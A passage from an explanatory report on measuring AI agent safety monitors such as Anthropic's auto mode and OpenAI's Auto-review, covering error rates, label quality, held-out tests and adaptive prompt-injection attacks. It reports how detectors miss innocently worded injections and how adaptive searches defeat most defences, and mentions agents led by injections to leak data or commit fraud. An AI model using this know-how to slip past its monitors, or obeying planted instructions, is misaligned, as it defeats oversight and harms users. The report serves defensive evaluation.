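Codex also stops after three consecutive denials, but its second limit counts only recent ones. According to OpenAI, Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after ten denials within the last 50 reviews. Older denials drop out of the count, so they don't keep adding up over a long harmless turn as they do in an auto mode session. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

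### When people have to read the alarms

A monitor that blocks can work tolerably well at low precision, because software handles most of the false alarms. A monitor that only alerts sends each one to a person. Suppose a company's agents make a million reviewed calls a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. At auto mode's error rates, the monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms and 83 true ones. If it blocked, the agents would make about 4,000 unnecessary retries. If it alerted, and each false alarm took an analyst five minutes to dismiss, the company would need more than 40 full-time analysts.

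Security teams already deal with queues of this kind. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that had failed, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a business reason. These were conventional security alerts, but agent monitors are also likely to produce many alerts about legitimate activity, because users sometimes want an agent to delete a database.

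People stop trusting alarms that are usually false. Axelsson thought that even 50% false alarms would be too many for most operators, but based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Teams may also write exclusions that stop a rule from firing on familiar activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist, so today's false alarms can cause the monitor to miss things later.

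Kekatos and colleagues consider their rule-based monitor too imprecise for blocking but suitable for choosing sessions for human review. It caught 70.1% of successful attacks. If 1% of sessions were successful attacks, 1,000 sessions would produce about 290 false alarms and seven real ones. That may be acceptable for a small number of high-stakes sessions, but not for a large company's everyday traffic.

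An engineer at Nuro began building a monitor that approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest, around 100 per thousand, to a person on Slack for a decision. He shelved it when auto mode became available.

Companies can reduce the number of alarms that people must review by having further automated checks examine each one first. Auto mode's second stage checks the first stage's alarms in this way. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of alarms from the first stage alone would be real, compared with 17% from the two stages together. OpenAI's internal monitoring system had four automated layers ahead of the human responders by October 2026. A buyer of a system like this should ask how many alarms reach people, what share of those are real, and how many real incidents the intermediate layers dismiss.

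## Checking sample sizes and labels

Every published error rate is based on a limited number of labelled cases. If there are few cases, the rate can be far from the monitor's true performance by chance. Bad labels can also make the rate wrong, however many cases there are. A buyer can calculate the effect of chance, but to judge the labels they need to know who made them and how.

### Putting a range around a published rate

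Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which corresponds to nine misses. A 95% confidence interval expresses how uncertain such a rate is. If someone repeated the test many times with new cases from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true miss rate. One version that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, its limits are

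[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For nine misses in 52, the part in square brackets is 0.210 ± 0.109. Dividing by 1.074 gives limits of 9% and 30%. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of its overeager cases, which falls within that range. So even if the two companies had used comparable cases, chance could account for the gap between their miss rates.

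The same formula gives these ranges for other figures discussed earlier:

| Published rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, false positives on employee calls | 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Anthropic, misses on synthetic data leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| Anthropic, misses on real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 9% to 30% |
| NeuralTrust, misses on pages read by browser agents | 10 of 53 | 11% to 31% |

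OpenAI gives no sample sizes for its figures, so they can't go in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's 90.3% recall on overeager actions would be 75% to 97% with 31 cases, but 88% to 92% with 1,000.

Multiplying a rate by its sample size should also give roughly a whole number if the rate is a simple proportion of cases. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier has a reported miss rate of 6.6%, but 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4, which implies some averaging or weighting. If Anthropic averaged several runs, the extra runs would smooth out the classifier's randomness but wouldn't add new cases, so the range for the true miss rate would still be roughly 2% to 17%.

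*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tests whether a small open model obeys planted instructions, passes this check because its rates convert to whole numbers out of 24. The counts had to be reconstructed from the rates because the raw log was gone. The sample is small, so the uncertainty is wide, and at one attack level the interval runs from 31% to 69%.

Differences between two rates need the same care. Ray tested one monitor on banking tasks at a setting where it held back 35% of the agent's calls. Successful attacks fell from 12 in 144 runs to 9 in 144. A vendor could advertise that as a 25% reduction, but if the monitor had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 65% of the time.

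### When a test finds no failures

A perfect score doesn't mean the true miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, the 95% upper limit on the true rate. This approximation is called the rule of three. Other methods give slightly different limits. Ray reports an upper limit of 2.6% for zero successful attacks in 144 runs, where the rule of three gives 2.1%.

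*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls against 22 patterns before they run. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in the test. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, or one attack in 16.

The limits for individual types of attack are much higher. For samples this small the rule of three is too rough, so these limits come from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

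| Type of attack | Blocked | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (malicious database commands) | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Prompt injection | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Shell injection | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Sensitive files | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| Payloads hidden in deeply nested arguments | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Data exfiltration | 2 of 2 | 78% |

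A buyer worried mainly about data theft can learn almost nothing from two cases. These limits are also valid only if the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks a customer will face. Yuan and colleagues instead selected known techniques and acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants.

The firewall also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, with an interval of 0.6% to 2.6%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which one of the firewall's patterns mistakes for an attack. The false alarm rate could therefore be far above 2.6% at a company whose agents run such queries all day, or almost zero at one whose agents never use a database.

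Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. For each Claude model running auto mode, the Trajectory Labs test recorded no successes in 720 injection attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every run of a scenario would give the same result, the other nine runs add no information, and the limit is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

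The truth is probably somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario, and each scenario has *m* attempts, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent attempts is

total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.24 | 228 | 1.3% |
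| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

The correlation of 0.24 is a rough estimate based on *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, which ran each prompt twice and found the attempts "close to independent", with a dispersion ratio of 1.24. If that is the usual ratio of observed variance to the variance expected under independence, the correlation is about 0.24. This has little effect on the upper limit with two attempts per prompt, but triples it with ten. The model tested was tiny by current standards, so the correlation for a frontier model could be quite different.

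Trajectory Labs' results could provide a better estimate, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't break them down by scenario. The 5.83% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review corresponds to 42 successes, which could have come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time or from 42 that worked once each. Without that breakdown, 4% is the safer limit for a buyer concerned with new scenarios.

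Counting calls can also make a sample look larger than it is. *PACE* (2026), which tests a system for restricting what agents may do, reports that the system blocked all 157 forbidden calls that an automated attacker provoked. The paper notes that these calls don't enlarge its sample of 30 attack cases. Thirty cases without a failure would support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, while treating the 157 calls as independent would give 2%. *GRAD* (2026) likewise counts its 70 attack runs as only 35 independent tasks.

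Even a large sample with no successful attacks can't show that a monitor works if the attacks would have failed without it. On office tasks, Ray counted no successful attacks in 560 runs, whether or not a monitor was running. In the Trajectory Labs test, the 0.09% average success rate without auto mode corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the attempts without it.

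### Who decided what was dangerous

Confidence intervals are calculated as if every label were correct. When dangerous actions are rare, a few wrong labels can distort the miss rate more than chance does. In the invented example at the start, the monitor allowed four of 20 dangerous calls, a miss rate of 20%. Suppose the reviewers had mislabelled ten of the 980 harmless calls, about 1%, as dangerous. The monitor would probably have allowed nine or ten of those, and its measured miss rate would have risen to about 45%.

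Some disagreements over labels are about policy, so more careful labeling won't settle them. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes a monitor built at Uber, includes 180 test messages that combine a legitimate request with a malicious or irrelevant one. The monitor blocked 92% of them. Its false positive rate is 3.6% if blocking such messages is correct and 17.1% if they should be allowed, even though the monitor's decisions are the same in both cases. Chance alone would give a range of only about 3% to 5% around the lower figure. Most buyers would want to block a request to book a flight that also included an instruction to send data to a stranger, but they might disagree about one that also asked for a poem.

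**User approvals** are plentiful because every permission prompt produces one. They record what a user let through, often without careful judgement, and in Anthropic's experiment people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A monitor tested against approvals therefore gets credit for repeating users' mistakes, and the 99.1% approval rate for OpenAI's monitor may include some of that credit. Refusals are also unreliable, since a user may refuse a safe action because it isn't what they wanted.

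**Employee reports** are usually about real problems, but they only cover problems that somebody noticed, so a monitor's agreement with them can't give its miss rate. Suppose agents take 100 dangerous actions, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are subtle, and employees report 20 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 40 obvious actions and six of the subtle ones flags every reported incident but misses 54% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions have a milder form of this bias, which the 9% to 30% interval doesn't account for.

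**Model judges** can label thousands of cases cheaply, but they may make the same mistakes as the monitor, particularly if both come from the same developer. When both miss a dangerous action, it counts as a correct approval, which makes the measured miss rate too low. Ji and colleagues reduced this risk in their stress test of auto mode by giving their judge the list of authorized targets, which the classifier didn't have. A human checker still disagreed with 12% of a sample of 50 labels (interval 6% to 24%). Label errors at that rate could put the true overall miss rate outside the published range of 73.8% to 87.4%.

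*Persona Guardrail* describes a better procedure for production traffic. A stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the monitor's decision, so the decision can't influence its judgment. Independent reviewers then settle every disagreement and check a sample of the agreements, because mistakes that the judge and the monitor share can only be found there. The paper reports that in production the monitor blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allowed fewer than 2% of bad ones, but it gives no sample size for either figure.

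The labels in the paper's public benchmark follow the same written list of permitted requests that the monitor enforces. The benchmark can therefore measure how faithfully the monitor applies the list, but if the list permits a dangerous request, the benchmark will count the monitor as correct when it accepts that request.

**Human experts** can recognize technical dangers that ordinary users miss, but they often lack context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge its code review model's comments. The engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Judging an agent's actions is probably harder. When an agent deletes old branches, for example, an outside expert may not know who owns them or what the user meant by "old". The expert may then label an authorized deletion dangerous,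 or assume that an unauthorized one was fine. The person who gave the instruction can often say whether the deletion was authorized, if asked soon afterwards.

Experts can also disagree about how serious an action must be before a monitor should stop it, as with the missed injections in the test by Trębacz and colleagues. If a report marks such cases as disputed and gives the miss rate with and without them, buyers can apply their own standard.

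A block rate is calculated without labels, so it isn't an error rate. The invented monitor would still have a 6.5% block rate if all 65 blocked calls were harmless and it had missed every dangerous one. *Persona Guardrail* also warns that disagreements between an old policy and a new one running in shadow mode aren't estimates of error.

### Estimating misses from allowed actions

Labelling the alarms tells a company how many dangerous actions the monitor caught. To find out how many it missed, someone has to look at actions the monitor allowed. The simplest method is to label a random sample of them, multiply the share found to be dangerous by the total number allowed, and calculate

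estimated miss rate = estimated misses ÷ (estimated misses + dangerous actions caught)

Checking a random sample of allowed calls works well when dangerous calls are common and badly when they are rare. Suppose a monitor with auto mode's published error rates reviews 100,000 calls, one in 1,000 of them dangerous. It catches 83 dangerous calls, raises 400 false alarms and allows 99,517 calls, of which 17 are dangerous. A random sample of 3,000 allowed calls would contain 0.5 misses on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with no misses would show only that up to 0.1% of the allowed calls might be dangerous. That would be about 100 misses against 83 catches, so after paying people to read 3,000 calls, the company still could not rule out a miss rate of 55%.

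Labelling errors make this worse. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless calls as dangerous, the sample will contain about six false misses for every real one. A second reviewer needs to confirm each apparent miss before it counts.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on calls that the monitor nearly blocked. For a monitor that produces a score, these are the calls just below the threshold. Auto mode's two stages offer something similar, because the calls that the first stage flagged and the second released are more suspicious than the rest. Anthropic's published rates imply the following split:

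| Calls the reviewers sample from | Number of calls | Misses among them | Misses expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed calls | 99,517 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Flagged by the first stage, released by the second | About 8,100 | About 10 | 3.9 |
| Allowed by the first stage | About 91,400 | About 7 | 0.2 |

Reviewers would find misses more than seven times as fast if they sampled only the released calls. But they would never find the seven misses that the first stage allowed, so their estimate of the miss rate would be too low. They have to sample both groups and weight the results. If they read half of the released calls and one in 100 of the calls the first stage allowed, each miss among the released calls counts as two and each first-stage miss counts as 100. The estimate is right on average, but one unexpected first-stage miss can more than double it.

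Another detector's score may help find dangerous actions that the monitor confidently rates as safe. OpenAI uses LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models, to choose data for safety evaluations of conversations. The same approach could select agent actions for review, but the random sample of everything else would still be necessary because the selecting models also miss some dangerous actions.

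Because dangerous actions are rare, a tester can plant them in realistic sessions, without letting them run, and count how many the monitor allows. The tester chooses how many to plant and knows each label in advance. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used planted commands, and auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053, or 11%. The confidence interval is 9% to 13% if the commands were independent, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the ambiguous cases where it has struggled most.

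A company can also plant known cases among the actions its human reviewers read. If the reviewers overlook three in ten, they are probably overlooking some of the monitor's real misses too, and the company should raise its estimate of those misses accordingly.

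## Testing on kinds of attack the monitor was not built on

A confidence interval describes how well a monitor would do on more cases like those in the test. But attackers invent new methods, and a customer's documents and tools differ from the developer's, so the miss rate in use can fall far outside the interval. Testers can only find out how well a monitor detects unfamiliar attacks by including some that the developer didn't use to build it.

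### How a random split flatters a detector

Developers often combine several public datasets of attacks and harmless text, train a detector on most of the examples and test it on a random sample of the rest. The detector hasn't seen the test examples before, but they come from the same sources as the training examples. If every harmless example is a business email and every attack is a role-playing prompt from one website, a detector could get a perfect score by learning to recognize emails. It would then miss an attack instruction planted in an email.

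In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the AI security company Zenity, measured how much this matters using 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples included jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, attempts to extract passwords, and injections hidden in emails and tool results, along with ordinary emails and questions. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless samples. For those 11, knowing which dataset a sample came from was enough to label it correctly. A classifier trained to tell the datasets apart identified a sample's source correctly 96.6% of the time.

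The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processed each sample. Fomin tested them first on random splits, then on each of the 17 datasets after training on the other 16. The AUC was lower in the second test for all four language models.

| Language model | AUC, random splits | AUC, each dataset held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
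| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the drop at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give nearly 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scored lower than a randomly chosen harmless sample rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

All four detectors had near-perfect AUCs on random splits, but those scores did not indicate which detector would fail, or on which attacks. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool results, from training, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

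Detectors can also wrongly flag harmless text of a kind they weren't trained on. The Llama detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron archive of business correspondence when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it hadn't. With Enron held out, most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks, so the detector may have learned to treat emails as suspicious. A company that runs a new detector on its own email could also get many false alarms until someone calibrates it.

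It is less clear why the AUC dropped. Removing the 14 features that looked most like dataset shortcuts changed it by only 0.1 points, and none of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, whose scales may differ. Even so, the drop would matter to a buyer, because an operator has to choose a threshold before the new attacks arrive.

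These were research detectors, so a buyer can't assume that a vendor's AUC would fall by the same eight points. But the results are a good reason to ask how a vendor split its data between training and testing. For example, NeuralTrust's 99.8% recall on injections was measured on data from the same sources its model had trained on.

### Examples, datasets and attack families

Vendors may call a test "held-out" whichever of these they kept back:

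| Kept out of training | What a low miss rate shows |
|---|---|
| Random examples | The detector handles more cases from sources it knows |
| A whole dataset | It handles a new source, though perhaps a familiar kind of attack |
| A whole attack family | It handles a kind of attack absent from its training data |

Holding out a dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. Fomin's collection had two sets of direct requests for harmful content, AdvBench and HarmBench. The detector caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin held out one set at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin held out both. For injections hidden in other material, accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% with one set held out at a time to 61.6% with all three held out. The three injection sets were probably so different that training on two did little to help with the third. On one of them, accuracy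 rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other two from training.

A detector can also pass a test on unseen attack families for the wrong reason. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Its developers trained it on three of four families of these attacks and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. AdvGuard missed about one attack in 4,000 and raised no false alarms.

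That is an excellent result for a narrow problem, since all four families have the same goal. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognizing that pool and flagging everything else. The test would be more convincing if the harmless test prompts also came from sources not used in training.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers may have trained on them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap between one released detector's published training data and the benchmark cited in its favour. The paper also notes that the reported results for several detectors released in 2026 come from their developers' own test sets or from sets derived from AgentDojo. When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot check for such overlap, so a buyer needs test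 cases that have never been public.

No test covers every family of attacks, so it helps when a vendor lists what it left out. Goehausen and Sousa group Gate's test samples by family. Direct injections make up 38.5% of the samples and indirect ones 12.6%. They also list attacks they didn't test, including shell commands embedded in prompts, injections in long documents, and instructions planted in an agent's memory that take effect in a later session. A company whose agents keep a long-term memory can see from this list that the published results don't cover one of its main risks.

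### Detectors that are confidently wrong

A detector's score may give no sign that it has missed an unfamiliar attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset data, then kept that threshold for other material, including jailbreak prompts and instructions planted in emails and tables. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

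Each detector outputs a probability that its input is an attack. For the attacks the detectors missed, this probability averaged between 0.00 and 0.01, so a slightly lower threshold would catch few of them. Reviewers who read only the inputs that nearly set off an alarm wouldn't find them either.

Calibration error, a standard check on such probabilities, can hide the problem. It measures the gap between the probabilities a detector gives and how often attacks occur. For Prompt-Guard-2 on one set of planted instructions, the error was 0.06 across all items, which looks good, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document a probability of zero would miss all 60 attacks, yet its overall calibration error would be only 60 ÷ 838, or about 0.07. If attacks made up a smaller share of the set, that error would be even lower.

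All three detectors did poorly on injections with innocent wording, such as an instruction in an email to reply in another language. Biswas varied the wording and the placement of instructions separately, and found that the detectors reacted to harmful wording and largely ignored whether a document contained an instruction to the model. Many of the missed injections worked when Biswas ran them on two small language models, and most of the injections that worked were ones the detectors had missed. The tests used only 60 harmful and 150 innocently worded injections, and larger models might have resisted more of them.

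### From judging text to judging tool calls

Wording is an even poorer guide to whether a tool call is dangerous. The command to delete an old branch is the same whether the branch belongs to the user or a colleague. A detector that does very well on prompts may therefore do badly on an agent's actions, and some detectors can't be used for this at all. Fomin could not run Prompt-Guard-2 or Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on InjecAgent because neither accepts descriptions of an agent's tools.

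Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on two small test sets. On 60 tool calls assembled for the study, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' requests. According to Ray, this is because Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly match the rules an agent can break. For example, emailing a confidential file to a stranger involves no hateful or violent text.

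This comparison shows that recall on one set of violations poorly predicts recall on another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from text to tool calls. Ray presented the AgentDojo goals as plain instructions, so Llama Guard did better on the tool calls. There were only 35 goals, so the 95% interval for the 54% figure is 38% to 70%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *TraceSafe*. They took recordings of agents completing tasks correctly and edited one step in each to introduce a problem, such as an injection in a tool's output or a password passed to a weather service. This produced about 90 recordings for each of 12 types of problem. They then asked 13 general-purpose models and seven specialized guardrails whether each recording was safe.

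An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught every case in which the agent leaked a user's personal details, a hazard that also occurs in ordinary text. It caught only about 3% of the injections in tool descriptions and 2% of those in tool outputs. The general-purpose models tended to flag too much instead. GPT-5 mini flagged at least 78% of every type of problem, but also 83% of the harmless recordings.

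No model's average accuracy on safe and unsafe recordings exceeded about 63% on this yes-or-no question, where guessing would give 50%. Some models did much better when asked to identify the kind of problem. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, caught 83% of the problems and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless recordings, which is far too many false alarms for most uses.

Chen and colleagues also compared how well the models judged the recordings with their scores on other tests. The correlation was about 0.8 with a test of handling structured data and 0.63 with a coding test, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that a guardrail must be able to read nested data and tool definitions before it can recognize a danger in them.

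That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations may exaggerate it. Seven of the 12 types of problem are technical faults, such as a missing data type or an outdated tool, and spotting those depends on reading structured data. The jailbreak test also measured whether a model resists jailbreaks, which is a different skill from recognizing them in someone else's prompt. If the calculation covered only the 13 general-purpose models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.05 would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.6.

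A monitor for tool calls also has to work out who asked for the action. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases, each pair with an identical tool call and identical surrounding text. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, so the user had not authorized it. A judge using a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave both cases the same score in every pair. A 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 15 pairs and tied on the rest, while a 7-billion-parameter model got 116 pairs right.

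The larger model's success suggests that poor transfer isn't inevitable. Anthropic and OpenAI run their action monitors on much more capable models than these, so the weak results for small guardrails don't apply to auto mode or Auto-review. These weak results matter most to a buyer whose vendor sells a small text classifier as protection for agents. That buyer needs test results on tool calls in the format its own agents use.

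### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Fomin and AdvGuard's developers had the held-out data throughout. Having an outsider keep the attacks makes it harder for a developer to tune a monitor to the test, even by accident. Anthropic published the results of two such tests of auto mode in August 2026.

In the first, Apollo Research, an AI safety company based in the UK, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

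The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. On the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic doesn't report the miss rate on the held-out set alone, which would be a better guide to new attacks. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, catching half of those and missing 2% of the ones it used to catch would leave a miss rate of 7.8%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the original miss rate may have differed between the two sets.

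One reason to expect the improvement to carry over to new kinds of attack is that Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project has unsaved changes. Knowing that a repository is public helps the classifier recognize any attempt to leak code there, including by methods neither company has thought of. A list of Apollo's successful attacks would have been much less useful against new ones.

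Anthropic doesn't report the classifier's false positive rate before and after the change, so a buyer can't rule out that some of the improvement came from blocking more of everything. It also doesn't say whether the held-out set contained new kinds of attack or only new examples of the kinds Apollo had shared. Apollo made both sets, so they may have a lot in common. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

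### Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code and Codex

The second test was the injection evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which withheld all 72 scenarios from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful to the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review.

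The zeros are good news for someone choosing a complete product, although the true rate on new scenarios could be as high as about 4%. The test can't show whether Anthropic's monitor is better than OpenAI's, because the Claude models gave Anthropic's monitor almost nothing to stop.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had faced them before. It's hard to tell which company this favoured. Attacks that work on one Claude model may be more likely to work on its successors, which would have made the test harder for Anthropic. But developers usually try to fix the previous model's weaknesses, which would have made it easier. Developing new attacks against each model would have been fairer but more expensive.

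The setup may also have affected the comparison. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks, so customers who use OpenAI's own extension might see an attack success rate below 5.83%. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one, so the OpenAI model wasn't at a disadvantage in reasoning effort.

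Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. It couldn't prepare for the scenarios because they were kept from it, but it still decided what to commission and what to publish. The test used the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement on 7 August, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the comparison.

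Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August a security researcher published a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios.

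## Testing against attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs hid its 72 scenarios from the developers, but it used the same attacks throughout. A real attacker who fails at first can look at what happened, revise the attack and try again. Security researchers call a test static if its list of attacks is fixed, and adaptive if the attacker revises them.

Static tests simulate untargeted attacks reasonably well, such as planting the same text on thousands of web pages in the hope that some agent obeys it. But they poorly simulate an attacker who wants one company's customer records and will keep searching for whatever the monitor misses. A monitor that stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list has a 1% miss rate, but an attacker who finds the one it misses can use it repeatedly.

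In adaptive tests, the attack success rate is usually the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of tries, not the share of individual attempts that succeed.

### The 2025 study of 12 defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attacks came from several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

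Four of the defences were detectors that scan text for attacks, which makes them the closest of the 12 to a commercial monitor. The researchers ran an automated search against each one on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 tries per scenario. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
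|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The search broke 71% of the scenarios defended by PIGuard, which was still the best result of the four detectors. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack result might have thought PIGuard had solved the problem. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors would resist even this well after being tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

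With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so it couldn't show whether any detector helped. The adaptive search showed that Model Armor and PIGuard did. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

Like the earlier results for text detectors, these figures don't apply directly to auto mode or Auto-review. The search also received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every try, which many real attackers wouldn't see. The researchers left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The study is a strong reason to distrust results from fixed sets of attacks, but it doesn't show that every defence will fail.

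### The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo tasks using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

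The comparison probably overstates the gap. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40. In choosing those 40, they favoured cases where a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent, so the adaptive attackers had easier targets. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would have made the comparison fairer.

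Attack success rates also varied widely with the adaptive method used, from 22.5% to 50% across six methods tested against PIGuard. A vendor that ran only the weakest method could truthfully report an adaptive attack success rate of 22.5%. Averaged over all six, attacks succeeded in 33.8% of cases with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence, so PIGuard gave no measurable protection on these cases.

### Resistance at different budgets

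A resistance figure means little unless it is reported with the attacker used and the number of tries allowed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a group of cooperating AI agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust of the seven models they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tries, but in only 66% through all 320. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, it resisted in every scenario through 150 tries.

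None of these results comes from testing a monitor, because Google switched off the safeguards outside the model. The attackers were also trying to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model might resist more often if the goal were obviously damaging.

In one side test, the researchers left the outside safeguards on, and their search broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. This test used an older Gemini model and a different attacker, and the researchers report no matching run with the safeguards off, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards contributed.

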